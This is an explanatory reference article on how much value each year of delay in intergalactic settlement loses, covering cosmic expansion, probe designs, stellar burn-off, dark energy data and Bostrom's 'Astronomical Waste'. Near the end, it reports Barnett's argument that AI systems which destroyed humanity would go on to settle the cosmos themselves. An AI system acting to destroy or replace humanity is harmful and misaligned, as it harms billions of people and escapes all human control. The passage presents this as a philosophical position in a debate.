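# How much each year of delay in settling space costs: cosmic expansion, burning stars and the case for waiting

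## What would be delayed, and what could be lost

The cost of delay in space settlement is the share of all attainable resources that a civilization gives up by setting out for other galaxies later than it could have. The basic question is how much of that total is lost if settlement beyond our galaxy begins one year later. Philosophers who write about the long-term future have used estimates from cosmology to argue both for haste and for patience.

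Each year of delay in settling space permanently reduces the resources available to settlers, for two reasons. The accelerating expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of range of anything that leaves Earth, however fast it travels. Stars also keep burning, and unless someone has surrounded a star with collectors, its light escapes into space and nobody who arrives later can recover that energy.

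Either loss can be stated as an amount or as a share, and the choice changes how large it seems. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that expansion puts about three galaxies out of reach per year of delay, or about one part in five billion of everything reachable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened his well-known 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste" with absolute amounts, but Ord thinks the share is what matters for most purposes.

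It also matters what is delayed. Launch delay means postponing the departure of the first intergalactic probes. Use delay means taking control of resources but waiting to consume them. A civilization could delay use without delaying launch: it could send its probes at the first opportunity and have them gather fuel, then wait for trillions of years if it liked. Some authors argue that such waiting would be worthwhile because a colder universe allows more computation from the same energy. That argument gives no reason to launch late, since nobody can use a galaxy that has passed out of reach, at any temperature.

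### Why the reachable region is finite

Cosmologists describe the expansion with the scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to today. It equals 1 now and will equal 2 when the gaps between distant galaxies have doubled. Dividing a distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance, which removes the effect of expansion, so distant galaxies keep roughly fixed comoving positions. A galaxy now 10 billion light years away will be 20 billion light years away when a = 2, but its comoving distance will still be 10 billion light years.

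How fast a(t) grows depends on what space contains. The astrophysicist Tamara Davis (2026), in *The Expanding Universe*, derives the relation. For a spatially flat universe, and leaving out a trace of radiation, it reads:

H² = H₀² (Ω_M a⁻³ + Ω_Λ)

Here H is the growth rate of a divided by a, and H₀ is its present value. Ω_M, about 0.31, is matter's share of today's energy density. Ω_Λ, about 0.69, is the share of dark energy, the unidentified component that makes the expansion accelerate. The factor a⁻³ appears because matter thins out as space grows. In the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM (Λ for a constant dark energy, CDM for cold dark matter), dark energy does not thin out. So the matter term fades and H settles to a constant, which makes the growth exponential. By Ord's figures, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years.

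In a short time dt, a flash of light sent from Earth now crosses c·dt of actual space, but only c·dt/a(t) of comoving distance. Its total range is the sum of all those steps, ∫ c dt/a(t), from now into the infinite future. If the expansion were already exactly exponential, the light would cover about 8.7 billion comoving light years in the first 12 billion years. The distance covered would halve in each subsequent 12-billion-year period, so the total would approach 17.3 billion light years without ever reaching it. The true limit is a little lower, 16.5 billion light years, because matter still adds to the expansion rate today.

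Ord calls the sphere of that radius the affectable universe. It contains everything that a signal leaving Earth now at light speed could ever reach, including about 20 billion galaxies. That is less than 5% of the galaxies in today's observable universe, which extends to 46.4 billion light years. We can see that far because the most distant regions were much closer to us when they emitted the light now arriving.

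Leaving a year later removes the first year of travel from the same integral. That year covers the most comoving distance, a full light year, whereas a year of travel 12 billion years from now will cover less than half a comoving light year. The radius of the affectable universe therefore currently shrinks by one light year per year.

All of this assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density, and the evidence for that has become less secure. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model. *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) describes data that hint at a remote possibility of the expansion one day reversing. However, *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (Lea, 2026) reports that the acceleration itself has held up. The cost of delay depends more on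 the acceleration than on the constant density. If dark energy varies somewhat but the expansion keeps accelerating, Ord expects roughly similar results, with a finite number of reachable galaxies. If the acceleration ended for good, that limit would disappear, along with most of this part of the cost.

Gravity can hold a system together as space expands. Ord compares it to a spring joining two masses on a rubber sheet. If the spring is strong enough, the masses stay a constant distance apart as the sheet stretches. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other members of the Local Group, the small cluster of galaxies that includes Andromeda. Nagamine and Loeb, in *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, checked this with a simulation that started from the observed positions of nearby galaxies. By their criterion, a region stays bound if its density today is more than about 19 times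 the cosmic average for matter. The Local Group's density is more than 200 times that average.

The nearest large cluster, Virgo, lies some 50 million light years away. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, found that its mass is about a hundred times too small to hold us at that distance. In Nagamine and Loeb's simulation, the matter around our position drifts towards Virgo in comoving terms but never reaches it.

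Delaying launch doesn't risk losing the Local Group, but everything outside it will eventually move out of reach. Ord estimates that in about 150 billion years even light will be unable to reach the nearest neighbouring group. Busha and colleagues put the isolation of the Local Group at a cosmic age of 175 billion years, which is close to Ord's estimate given the uncertainty in the group's mass. A civilization that stayed at home until then could reach only 55 galaxies, by today's count, of the 20 billion originally within reach.

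### How long the launch itself would take

A limit for light matters in practice only if something that can settle a galaxy can travel at a comparable speed. The length of the launch matters too. If sending the probes took a hundred million years, a year's delay at the start would be negligible by comparison.

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) worked through a design for travel between galaxies. They wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens, by showing that crossing between galaxies takes few resources for any civilization that can cross between stars. Their method, which they call exploratory engineering, allows machines that nobody can build yet, provided that known physics permits them and a route to building them seems plausible.

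The payload is a machine that lands on an asteroid and uses the material it finds to build copies of itself and whatever else it needs. Robert Freitas's detailed 1980 design had a mass of 500 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg take as an upper bound. For the low end, they use the example of an acorn, which weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine for building a very large structure. They settle on 30 grams, including manipulator arms and the AI that runs the machine.

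The payload has to stop when it arrives, and the fuel for stopping has to travel with it. For a rocket near light speed the relation is

Δv = c · tanh[(I/c) · ln(m₀/m₁)]

where Δv is the speed to shed, m₀ the mass with fuel, m₁ the mass without it, and I a measure of how much push the fuel gives per unit of mass. The fuel requirement explodes as the speed rises. With nuclear fission, stopping 30 grams from half the speed of light takes a probe of about 31 tonnes; from 80% of light speed it takes 32 million tonnes. Each kind of engine therefore comes with its own sensible speed: fission at 50%, fusion at 80%, antimatter at 99%. A fourth version carries no braking rocket and relies on expansion, which slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes.

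Armstrong and Sandberg's scheme gets its energy by dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. It begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A tenth of the power goes into launching material into space, where machines turn it into more collectors, and these beam power back to speed up the digging. They allow five years to process each batch and get it into orbit, and they assume that half the planet is usable and that a third of the captured sunlight ends up as useful power. Dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, and because growth is exponential, most of the mass leaves in the last four years.

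The swarm then powers fixed launchers, such as coilguns, which accelerate a probe with magnetic fields. The launchers are assumed to be 50% efficient. Each probe flies straight to its target galaxy. Hopping from one galaxy to the next would save no energy, because a coasting probe takes longer to reach a far galaxy than a near one but needs no more energy.

Finally, dust can destroy a probe. At 99% of light speed, a grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of an exploding grenade. Getting one probe to a galaxy requires launching exp(dAρ) probes, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section (one square centimetre) and ρ is the density of dangerous grains. At the highest speed this is 31, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 40. The slower probes can survive larger grains, so two per galaxy are enough.

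The results are as follows, with distances converted to comoving light years. Launch times assume that all the swarm's power goes to the project.

| Launch speed | Braking | Probe mass (30 g payload) | Farthest reach | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g payload | Launch time, 500 t payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light | fission | 35 t | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
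| 80% of light | fusion | 15 t | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% of light | antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| 99% of light | none | 1 kg | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The six hours of the title are the fusion case, the slowest of the four.

Reach rises much faster than speed. Going from 50% to 99% of light speed does not quite double the speed, but it multiplies the number of galaxies by about 36. Part of this is geometry, since volume grows with the cube of the radius. The rest comes from coasting. Ord points out that a craft which kept up a constant half of light speed would get half as far as light. One that is launched at that speed and then drifts loses momentum to the expansion, and in Armstrong and Sandberg's figures it gets only about a quarter as far. (Their galaxy counts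 and Ord's 20 billion do not belong on one scale, because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies. By volume, their fastest probes cover somewhat more than half of what light could reach.)

The plausibility of this scenario depends most on full automation. Without machines that build machines, Mercury could not be dismantled in 31 years, and no payload could turn an asteroid into a civilization. Armstrong and Sandberg simply assume that people can eventually automate any task they can perform, and that self-copying machines and AI will plausibly be available within the next few millennia.

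They name rocket efficiency and dust as the most vulnerable parts of the design. Lower efficiency would add little time to the launch. They assume that fission rockets reach 90% of the theoretical yield. At 50%, which they say current reactor designs could exceed, the same equation gives a probe of roughly 3,500 tonnes instead of 35, and a launch of about two days instead of half an hour. They also leave out magnetic sails, which could brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field and save most of the fuel.

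Dust is more serious, because the number of probes required rises exponentially with its density. With ten times as many dangerous grains, the 31 probes per galaxy become 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion. Far fewer of the slower probes would be required, a thousand or so per galaxy at most, but Armstrong and Sandberg say that dust at that density would make it problematic to get beyond the Local Group.

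Whether the payload would survive the trip is harder to judge. On Ord's figures, half of the reachable galaxies are more than 30 billion years away even at light speed, and the payload has to work when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg reason that a payload that can lie inert between stars can probably do so between galaxies. That may be right, but it is an assumption they did not support with a calculation.

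The heavier payload is a useful check on the scheme because it doesn't require the most speculative miniaturization. Energy scales with mass, so a 500-tonne payload lengthens the launch from hours to between 754 and 11,400 years. Armstrong and Sandberg add that aiming at clusters of galaxies and spreading out from there could cut the energy by a factor of a hundred or a thousand, which would shorten even the longest launch to about a century or less.

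On the scale of cosmic expansion, 11,400 years is still very short, less than a millionth of the universe's present age, so the departure can be treated as a single event. A civilization with the necessary technology would lose very little by building and launching slowly. Nearly all of the loss from launch delay depends on how late the departure is.

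## The view that expansion costs about one part in five billion a year

Ord's estimate of the annual loss needs only the radius of the affectable universe, 16.5 billion light years, and its present rate of shrinkage, one light year per year. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so a small relative change in the radius changes the volume by three times as much:

relative loss rate = 3/r = 3/(16.5 billion) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per year

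That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. The figure of three galaxies a year comes from the same sphere. A shell one light year thick at that distance has a volume of about 3,400 cubic million light years. Ord uses a density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, so the shell contains about three. Three is an average, because galaxies cross the boundary in whole groups and clusters.

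The share of galaxies lost each year is more certain than the number. Small, faint galaxies are hard to detect, and if surveys found ten times as many galaxies, the estimated annual loss would rise to thirty. The estimated total would also rise tenfold, so the share would stay the same.

For longer delays Ord gives heavily rounded losses. The last column of the table is this reference's own, closer calculation from his parameters.

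| Length of delay | Share lost, Ord's rounding | Share lost, closer calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.018% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 0.18% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 1.8% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 17% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | 83% |

The fraction of reachable space lost each year hardly changes with time, at least until only a few neighbouring groups of galaxies are left. At any date it equals 3 divided by the actual distance to the boundary in light years, without the expansion divided out. That distance grows only from 16.5 to about 17.3 billion light years, so the fraction falls from 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and stays there. Reachable space therefore shrinks much as a radioactive sample decays, with a half-life of a little under four billion years.

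### What a year's wait has to buy

Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really." He treats the final outcome as a product of several factors, including the volume reached, the chance of surviving until launch, and the quality of what settlers achieve in each galaxy. A relative gain in one factor cancels an equal relative loss in another, so a year's wait makes up for the lost volume if it improves the chance of success, or the quality of the result, by one part in five billion.

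Ord uses the same threshold for speed, but the true threshold is lower. Volume grows with the cube of speed, so a speed gain of one part in 16.5 billion is enough to offset a year of expansion. Craft that are 0.1% faster reach 0.3% more volume, which is as much as expansion removes in about 16 million years.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, looks at a single destination instead. A craft that leaves d years late at speed v₂ still arrives before one that left on time at speed v₁ if

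L/v₁ > d + L/v₂

where L is the distance. Over a billion light years, near light speed, a gain of one part in a billion makes up for a year. Over three million light years the same gain saves about a day. Waiting for faster craft therefore makes sense for distant galaxies, which are the great majority, and much less for the nearest ones.

All this assumes that a civilization must delay launching to get better probes. If it can launch its first probes and keep working on better ones, the later probes will overtake the earlier ones, so there is no trade-off unless an early launch uses up something scarce or creates a danger of its own.

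The share lost is the right measure if delay improves the chance of avoiding extinction, the comparison that Bostrom also draws. The gain and the loss are then both proportional to everything reachable, so the total cancels out. If delay instead brings a benefit of fixed size, such as a year of convenience for people now alive, the total doesn't cancel, and the benefit has to be weighed against the loss of three galaxies. Ord's reasoning also assumes that value is proportional to resources. Someone who thinks the billionth galaxy adds less value than the first should care even less about the loss at the edge.

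### Slower craft

The calculation so far uses the speed of light. For a craft that maintains a constant fraction f of light speed, the reach is f times as large and shrinks by f light years per year, so the relative rate of loss is the same. A civilization limited to half of light speed could reach an eighth as many galaxies and would lose about four a decade. Ord considers the result reliable down to about 2% of light speed. Slower craft would stay within about 300 million light years, where the local clumping of galaxies matters.

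Holding a constant speed takes repeated acceleration, though, and a probe that simply coasts loses momentum in proportion to 1/a. If it starts at a fraction β₀ of light speed and has slowed to β at some later time, its maximum reach shrinks each year by

cβ₀ − H₀ ∫ β(1 − β²) c dt/a

The first term is the lost first year of travel. The second term partly offsets that loss, because a probe launched a year later has slowed for one year less and so moves a little faster at every later date than one launched a year earlier. The offset is small close to light speed, where extra momentum adds hardly any speed.

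For a launch at half the speed of light, the first term is 0.5 light years, and subtracting the refund of 0.26 leaves 0.24. The reach is 4.3 billion light years, so the relative rate is 3 × 0.24/(4.3 billion), or 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁰. The figures in the following table are this report's own calculations, using Ord's cosmological parameters.

| Launch speed | Farthest reach (light years) | Yearly shrinkage (light years) | Relative loss per year |
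|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light, coasting | 4.3 billion | 0.24 | 1.67 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 80% of light, coasting | 8.1 billion | 0.46 | 1.70 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 99% of light, coasting | 14.2 billion | 0.84 | 1.78 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Light itself | 16.5 billion | 1.00 | 1.82 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Ord's figure holds to within about 10% across this range. The method of travel matters far more than the launch date. Sandberg reports that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets 86% farther if it stops every billion years to accelerate again. This increases the reachable volume more than sixfold, enough to make up for a delay of ten billion years.

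These gains are limited, however. Going from 99% of light speed to light speed itself would add only about 56% to the volume, and expansion would cancel that gain in roughly two and a half billion years. A civilization whose craft already coast at 99% of light speed therefore could not justify waiting longer than that for a better engine.

### If dark energy changes

The future behavior of dark energy could change the figure much more. Cosmologists describe dark energy with the equation-of-state parameter w, its pressure divided by its energy density. As space expands, that density changes as a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the scale factor. At w = −1 the density stays constant, as ΛCDM assumes. Ord distinguishes three alternatives.

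If w lies between −1 and −1/3, dark energy thins out slowly, but the acceleration and the limit on how far settlers can travel both remain. If w is above −1/3, the acceleration and the limit both disappear. If w is below −1, dark energy becomes denser, and space grows faster than exponentially, becoming infinitely large within a finite time. This end, called the Big Rip, would tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms.

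The first two cases change the loss rate only modestly when w stays near −1, as the next table shows. The numbers in the table are again this reference's own calculations, with today's densities held fixed.

| Future of dark energy | Radius of the affectable universe (light years) | Relative loss per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| w stays at −1 | 16.5 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| w stays at −0.9 | 19.4 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
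| w stays at −1.1 | 14.3 billion | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, with a Big Rip in about 115 billion years |
| Acceleration ends, expansion continues | no limit | no permanent loss to expansion |
| Expansion reverses | the distance light covers before the collapse | 3 divided by that distance |

The main reason to take the alternatives seriously is data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey. Sound waves in the early universe left a characteristic spacing in the distribution of galaxies, which astronomers use as a ruler to trace how space has grown. In 2025 the DESI team combined its second set of measurements with data from exploding stars (supernovae) and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. According to *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026), the combined data favoured changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the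 supernova sample. If dark energy were constant, chance would produce a 2.8 sigma mismatch about once in 200 tries and a 4.2 sigma mismatch about once in 37,000. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before claiming a discovery. In the fits, w is below −1 in the distant past and above −1 more recently, which would mean that dark energy is now fading.

The evidence for changing dark energy weakened in 2026. The 4.2 sigma figure came from Dark Energy Survey supernovae, and *DESI DR2 Results IV* (2026) puts the preference at 3.2 sigma with the recalibrated version of that sample. Tucker (2026), in *Supernovae Unite*, merged the survey's data with another large collection, for a total of 2,884 supernovae, and found 2.5 or 3.1 sigma depending on the statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes a model for extra flexibility, gave changing dark energy only a weak advantage. Mukherjee and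 More (2026), in *Probing Dynamical Dark Energy with Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Cosmic Shear*, found 2.4 sigma when they left out the microwave background and added measurements of how matter bends the light of distant galaxies.

Cosmologists disagree about how strong the evidence is that dark energy changes over time. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) still calls it convincing after the supernova updates. *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?* (2026) points out that DESI's measurements alone remain compatible with ΛCDM. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) objects that analysts repeat the same test with every data release, which changes what a quoted significance means. It also cites a Bayesian comparison that slightly favours constant dark energy.

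Under ΛCDM, the DESI distances and the microwave background disagree by 2 to 3.7 sigma, according to *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (2026). Something seems to be wrong, but not necessarily with dark energy. The DESI paper tests another explanation, in which gas ionized by the first stars scattered more of the background light than astronomers have inferred. The European space telescope Euclid should help, but the data products needed for cosmology are not due until June 2027, according to Aussel (2026) in *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*.

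The loss from delay depends more on the future course of w than on its past. Most of these analyses fit the formula w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a), and Tucker's best values are −0.861 and −0.60. If the formula held indefinitely with these values, w would rise without limit as space grows, and acceleration would end in about ten billion years, when distances have grown by a factor of 1.8. In that case, expansion would cause no permanent loss. But the formula is a weak basis for a forecast, because it is a convenient summary of the past and no observation tests it beyond a = 1. The DESI paper finds w = −0.981 ± 0.022 about 3.7 billion years ago, the time these data constrain best. That is very close to the −1 of a constant density. One part in five billion remains a reasonable central estimate, with a real possibility that the true figure is zero.

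Ord doubts that a civilization would have infinite resources even if cosmic expansion did not limit its reach. Most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived to use it. And in a large enough universe, the settlers would eventually meet other civilizations expanding towards them, however rare civilizations are.

### Rivals

Suppose that another civilization expands towards us at our own speed v, and that the two frontiers will meet at a distance R from here. If we leave a year later, the rival keeps advancing during that year, and the meeting point moves towards us by half a year's travel, v/2. If such neighbours surround us on all sides, the relative loss per year is

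3v/(2R)

At nearly light speed and with R at one billion light years, the share lost to a year's delay is 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, or about one part in 670 million, eight times Ord's figure. (The formula and the numbers are this reference's own.) The absolute loss is much smaller than before, about one galaxy every 180 years, because much less territory is at stake. With R at 300 million light years, the share rises to 5 × 10⁻⁹. At 8.25 billion light years it falls to Ord's figure, and beyond that distance a year's delay loses a smaller share with rivals than it would in an empty universe.

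The galaxies lost in this way still get used, because someone else settles them. How bad the loss is depends on whether those neighbours would do anything worthwhile with them, which we can't learn from physics.

R is unknown. Ord estimates that a civilization that starts out in our cosmic era can compete with us for galaxies only if it is now within 33 billion light years. We would have little warning. We can't see an expansion until light from its start reaches us, and by then a civilization spreading at half the speed of light has already covered half the distance to us. One spreading at nearly the speed of light arrives almost as soon as we can see it expanding. An empty sky is therefore only weak evidence against fast neighbours that started recently.

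Competition within one civilization increases the loss from delay much more. Sandberg considers two groups that set out from the same place for the same galaxies, and he assumes that whoever arrives first keeps what it takes, since an occupier could destroy the resources rather than surrender them. While technology is still improving, both groups may do better to wait. The group with more resources can give its probes extra speed and win every target, which gives the weaker group a reason to launch early and in secret. Once both have reached the highest speed engineering allows, extra resources no longer help. If one group then leaves a year later than its rival, it reaches every galaxy they both want a year late and could lose them all.

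## The view that burning stars make delay enormously costly

Ord's figure of three galaxies a year doesn't include the starlight wasted in galaxies still within reach. "Astronomical Waste", by Bostrom, opens with that loss. An advanced civilization could use starlight to sustain worthwhile lives, so every second that starlight goes unused reduces the number of such lives that people could live. Bostrom addresses the essay to utilitarians who value a possible future life as much as a present one.

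Bostrom's main estimate covers only the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups that includes our own. A wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, lists the same inputs. The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars. Computers running on the energy output of one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, and a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. If a simulated brain has the same experiences as a biological one, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at a time, so each century of delay would lose 10³⁸ century-long lives. Bostrom gives the loss as about 10²⁹ lives per second. This is rounded up, since dividing 10³⁸ by the roughly three billion seconds in a century gives about 3 × 10²⁸.

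For readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he offers a lower figure. If each star supported ten billion biological people, the loss would be more than 10¹³ lives per second, or several thousand times the Earth's present population. He also cites a much higher estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside because no known technology could use all the energy it includes.

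The argument is strong because it holds across widely different inputs. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, and even the lower one far exceeds any ordinary loss from delay. Both cover a single supercluster, whereas Ord puts the number of stars in the affectable universe at 10²¹ to 10²³, at least a hundred million times as many as in the supercluster.

A reader who stopped there would conclude that utilitarians should hurry. Bostrom concludes that they should put safety first. Galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay we could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so it costs only a sliver of the total. An existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, would cost nearly all of it. He reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (Later writers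 often use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, as the EA Forum entry points out, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay.)

Bostrom doesn't derive the 10 million years in detail, but it is presumably one per cent of a billion years. A better figure depends on how quickly stars use up whatever settlers want from them.

### How much of a star is lost in a year

Suppose settlers can use a star only by collecting its light. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so each year uses up one part in 10¹⁰ of its lifetime output. The Sun is nearly halfway through its life, so it loses about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its remaining fuel each year, which is close to Ord's rate for expansion. Red dwarfs, which are small and dim, burn far more slowly. The smallest last for trillions of years and lose less than one part in 10¹² of their fuel a year.

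The loss is a much smaller share of the available energy if settlers can use a star's mass as well as its light. The Sun radiates the equivalent of 1.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms a year (by E = mc²), or 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its mass. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, put the loss over a Sun-like star's life at 6.79 × 10⁻⁴ of its mass, or just under 0.07%. When such a star burns out, more than 99.9% of its original mass-energy is still in its remnant and the gas it has shed.

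Whether that matters depends on how much of the mass settlers could turn into usable energy. The best-understood method is to drop matter into a black hole. The matter spirals inwards in a disk, friction heats it, and it radiates part of its mass as energy before it falls in. Ord gives the yield as 5.7% of the rest mass, about 84 times the share that a Sun-like star radiates over its life. Settlers who could do this would lose little by arriving after the stars had gone out.

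For a Sun-like star, the possible definitions of the resource give these losses:

| What counts as the resource | Share lost per year | Share lost over 10 billion years |
|---|---|---|
| The light it would give off anyway | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 100% |
| The energy from fusing all its hydrogen | 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 14% |
| The energy from dropping it into a black hole | 1.2 × 10⁻¹² | 1.2% |
| Its whole mass-energy | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.07% |

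The second row is there because the Sun will burn only a fraction of its hydrogen, mostly in the core. Extracting the rest and fusing it elsewhere would yield several times more energy than the Sun will release by itself.

There is little doubt about the physics of accretion, since astronomers observe it in quasars, the very bright centres of some distant galaxies. Black holes would not be scarce either. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that about 2.5% of the mass going into new stars ends up in them. Taking a star apart would also require relatively little energy, which for the Sun is a few millionths of its mass-energy. But nobody has shown how to dismantle a star, carry the material to a black hole and capture the radiation without destroying the collectors. Ord acknowledges that the method has "its own engineering obstacles". If they cannot be overcome, the first row of the table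 is the right one, and Bostrom's concern about unused starlight still applies.

A figure for all stars would be better than one for the Sun alone. Ord estimates the combined starlight of the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, which is equivalent to 1.4 × 10³⁷ kilograms of mass a year. Sandberg and colleagues list 1.88 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms of stars within 13.3 billion light years, which scales up to 3.6 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms within Ord's radius of 16.5 billion light years. Dividing the annual loss by this total shows that stars lose about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of their mass per year, a little over half the Sun's rate.

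This estimate is rough, since Ord's power figure has only one significant digit and the stellar mass includes white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have no fuel left. But an error of a factor of two or three would not change the comparison, because expansion removes resources thousands of times faster than stars radiate away their mass.

The two losses are much closer if only starlight counts. If the average star radiates the same 0.07% of its mass over its life, the stars as a whole use up about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of their lifetime fuel per year, a third of Ord's rate. The share of the remaining fuel would be somewhat higher.

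### Starlight that no launch date could save

Much of the light now going to waste would be lost even if the probes left today, because many reachable galaxies are so far away. On Ord's cosmological parameters, travellers at light speed would reach only about 9% of the reachable galaxies in the first 10 billion years, and half in 30 billion. In most of these galaxies, every Sun-like star now shining will have burned out before anyone could arrive. Settlers would still find red dwarfs and younger stars there, since Ord expects star formation to continue for at least another trillion years.

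Bostrom's choice of the Virgo Supercluster avoids this problem. Its galaxies are tens of millions of light years away, and the trip there is short compared with the life of a star like the Sun, so a year's delay wastes about a year of their starlight.

A delay at departure grows over longer distances, because the later craft has more expanding space to cross. If a craft travelling at light speed leaves one year late, it arrives about five years late at a galaxy at the median distance among those Ord counts as reachable. But most of the bright stars will be gone by then, so each of those five years will waste less light than a year does now.

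### How long a wait one percentage point would justify

Suppose that delay destroys a share r of all resources per year, and that the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe is P. Waiting t years costs a share rt of the expected value. Raising the chance by ΔP increases the expected value by a share ΔP/P. The two cancel when

t = ΔP/(rP)

If P is close to 1, raising it by one percentage point justifies a delay of t = 0.01/r years, where r is the fraction of value lost each year. Bostrom's 10 million years corresponds to an annual loss of 10⁻⁹. Ord's rate gives about 50 million years. The EA Forum entry uses 10⁻¹⁰, which gives 100 million years, and credits that rate to the researcher Paul Christiano. Part of the reasoning is that the universe has existed for about ten billion years, so natural processes are unlikely to destroy its value much faster than one part in ten billion a year.

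These rates leave out either expansion or starlight, or account for both only roughly. Adding the Sun's rate of fuel use to Ord's rate for expansion gives 3 or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ a year, so raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify waiting roughly 25 to 35 million years. Bostrom's figure of "over" 10 million years is therefore a cautious minimum. If survival is far from assured, the same gain justifies a longer delay, twice as long at P = 50%.

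The EA Forum entry gives a more realistic case, in which a decade of delay loses about a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe is an expected loss of a thousandth, a million times as much.

This comparison rests on three assumptions: that future people count fully, that waiting makes a catastrophe less likely, and that a catastrophe would leave the cosmos empty. Each has critics, whose recent arguments are mostly about when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

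### If only people alive today count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what follows if only existing people matter, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, the billions of unborn people in the 2003 essay don't count, and neither does the cosmic loss from delay. The main harm from waiting is instead that 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a superintelligence might have saved by curing disease and ageing.

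In his simplest model, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. The second figure is the life expectancy of someone who always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching superintelligence immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years gives an expected 42 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

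Some waiting is worthwhile when safety research can reduce the risk. The model assumes annual mortality of one in 40, so a year's wait has to raise the chance of success by about 2.5% of its current value. When the risk is low, reducing it by one percentage point justifies a delay of about five months, compared with 10 million years in the 2003 essay. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is eight months when it starts at 20% and a little over nine years when it starts at 50%. A preference for the near future can make it best never to launch, as happens in the model with a 3% annual discount rate, a 50% risk and no safety progress.

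Bostrom has not withdrawn the earlier result. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) cites the 2003 essay as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal standpoint, one that includes future generations. In a note at the top of the version he posted on a forum, Bostrom explains that he left that analysis for future work, which "might never get done".

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of using that restriction as a "deniability clause" for reckless advice. He objects that Bostrom's paper ignores what living people want. Many of them care about future generations, and he doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble, and the paper does not discuss consent.

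Bostrom's defence is that he analyses one perspective at a time and says so. That is a fair answer to the complaint about scope, but the objection about preferences applies even on a person-affecting view. If people alive today want their grandchildren to have a future, they would lose more in an extinction than their own remaining years, so the acceptable risk is lower.

### If AI would settle the cosmos instead

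In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) argues that Bostrom's 2003 comparison fits an asteroid better than it fits AI. An asteroid could end intelligent life on Earth and leave nobody to settle space. AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilization and expand. Barnett calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He says it would be a disaster for eight billion people, but the stars' energy would still be put to use.

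He also doubts that delay makes AI much safer. Aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them, and he expects AI to improve in the same way. He would accept a year's delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point, because he expects nearly a billion people to die in that decade whom faster medical progress might have saved. (At Bostrom's 170,000 a day, total deaths would come to about 620 million.)

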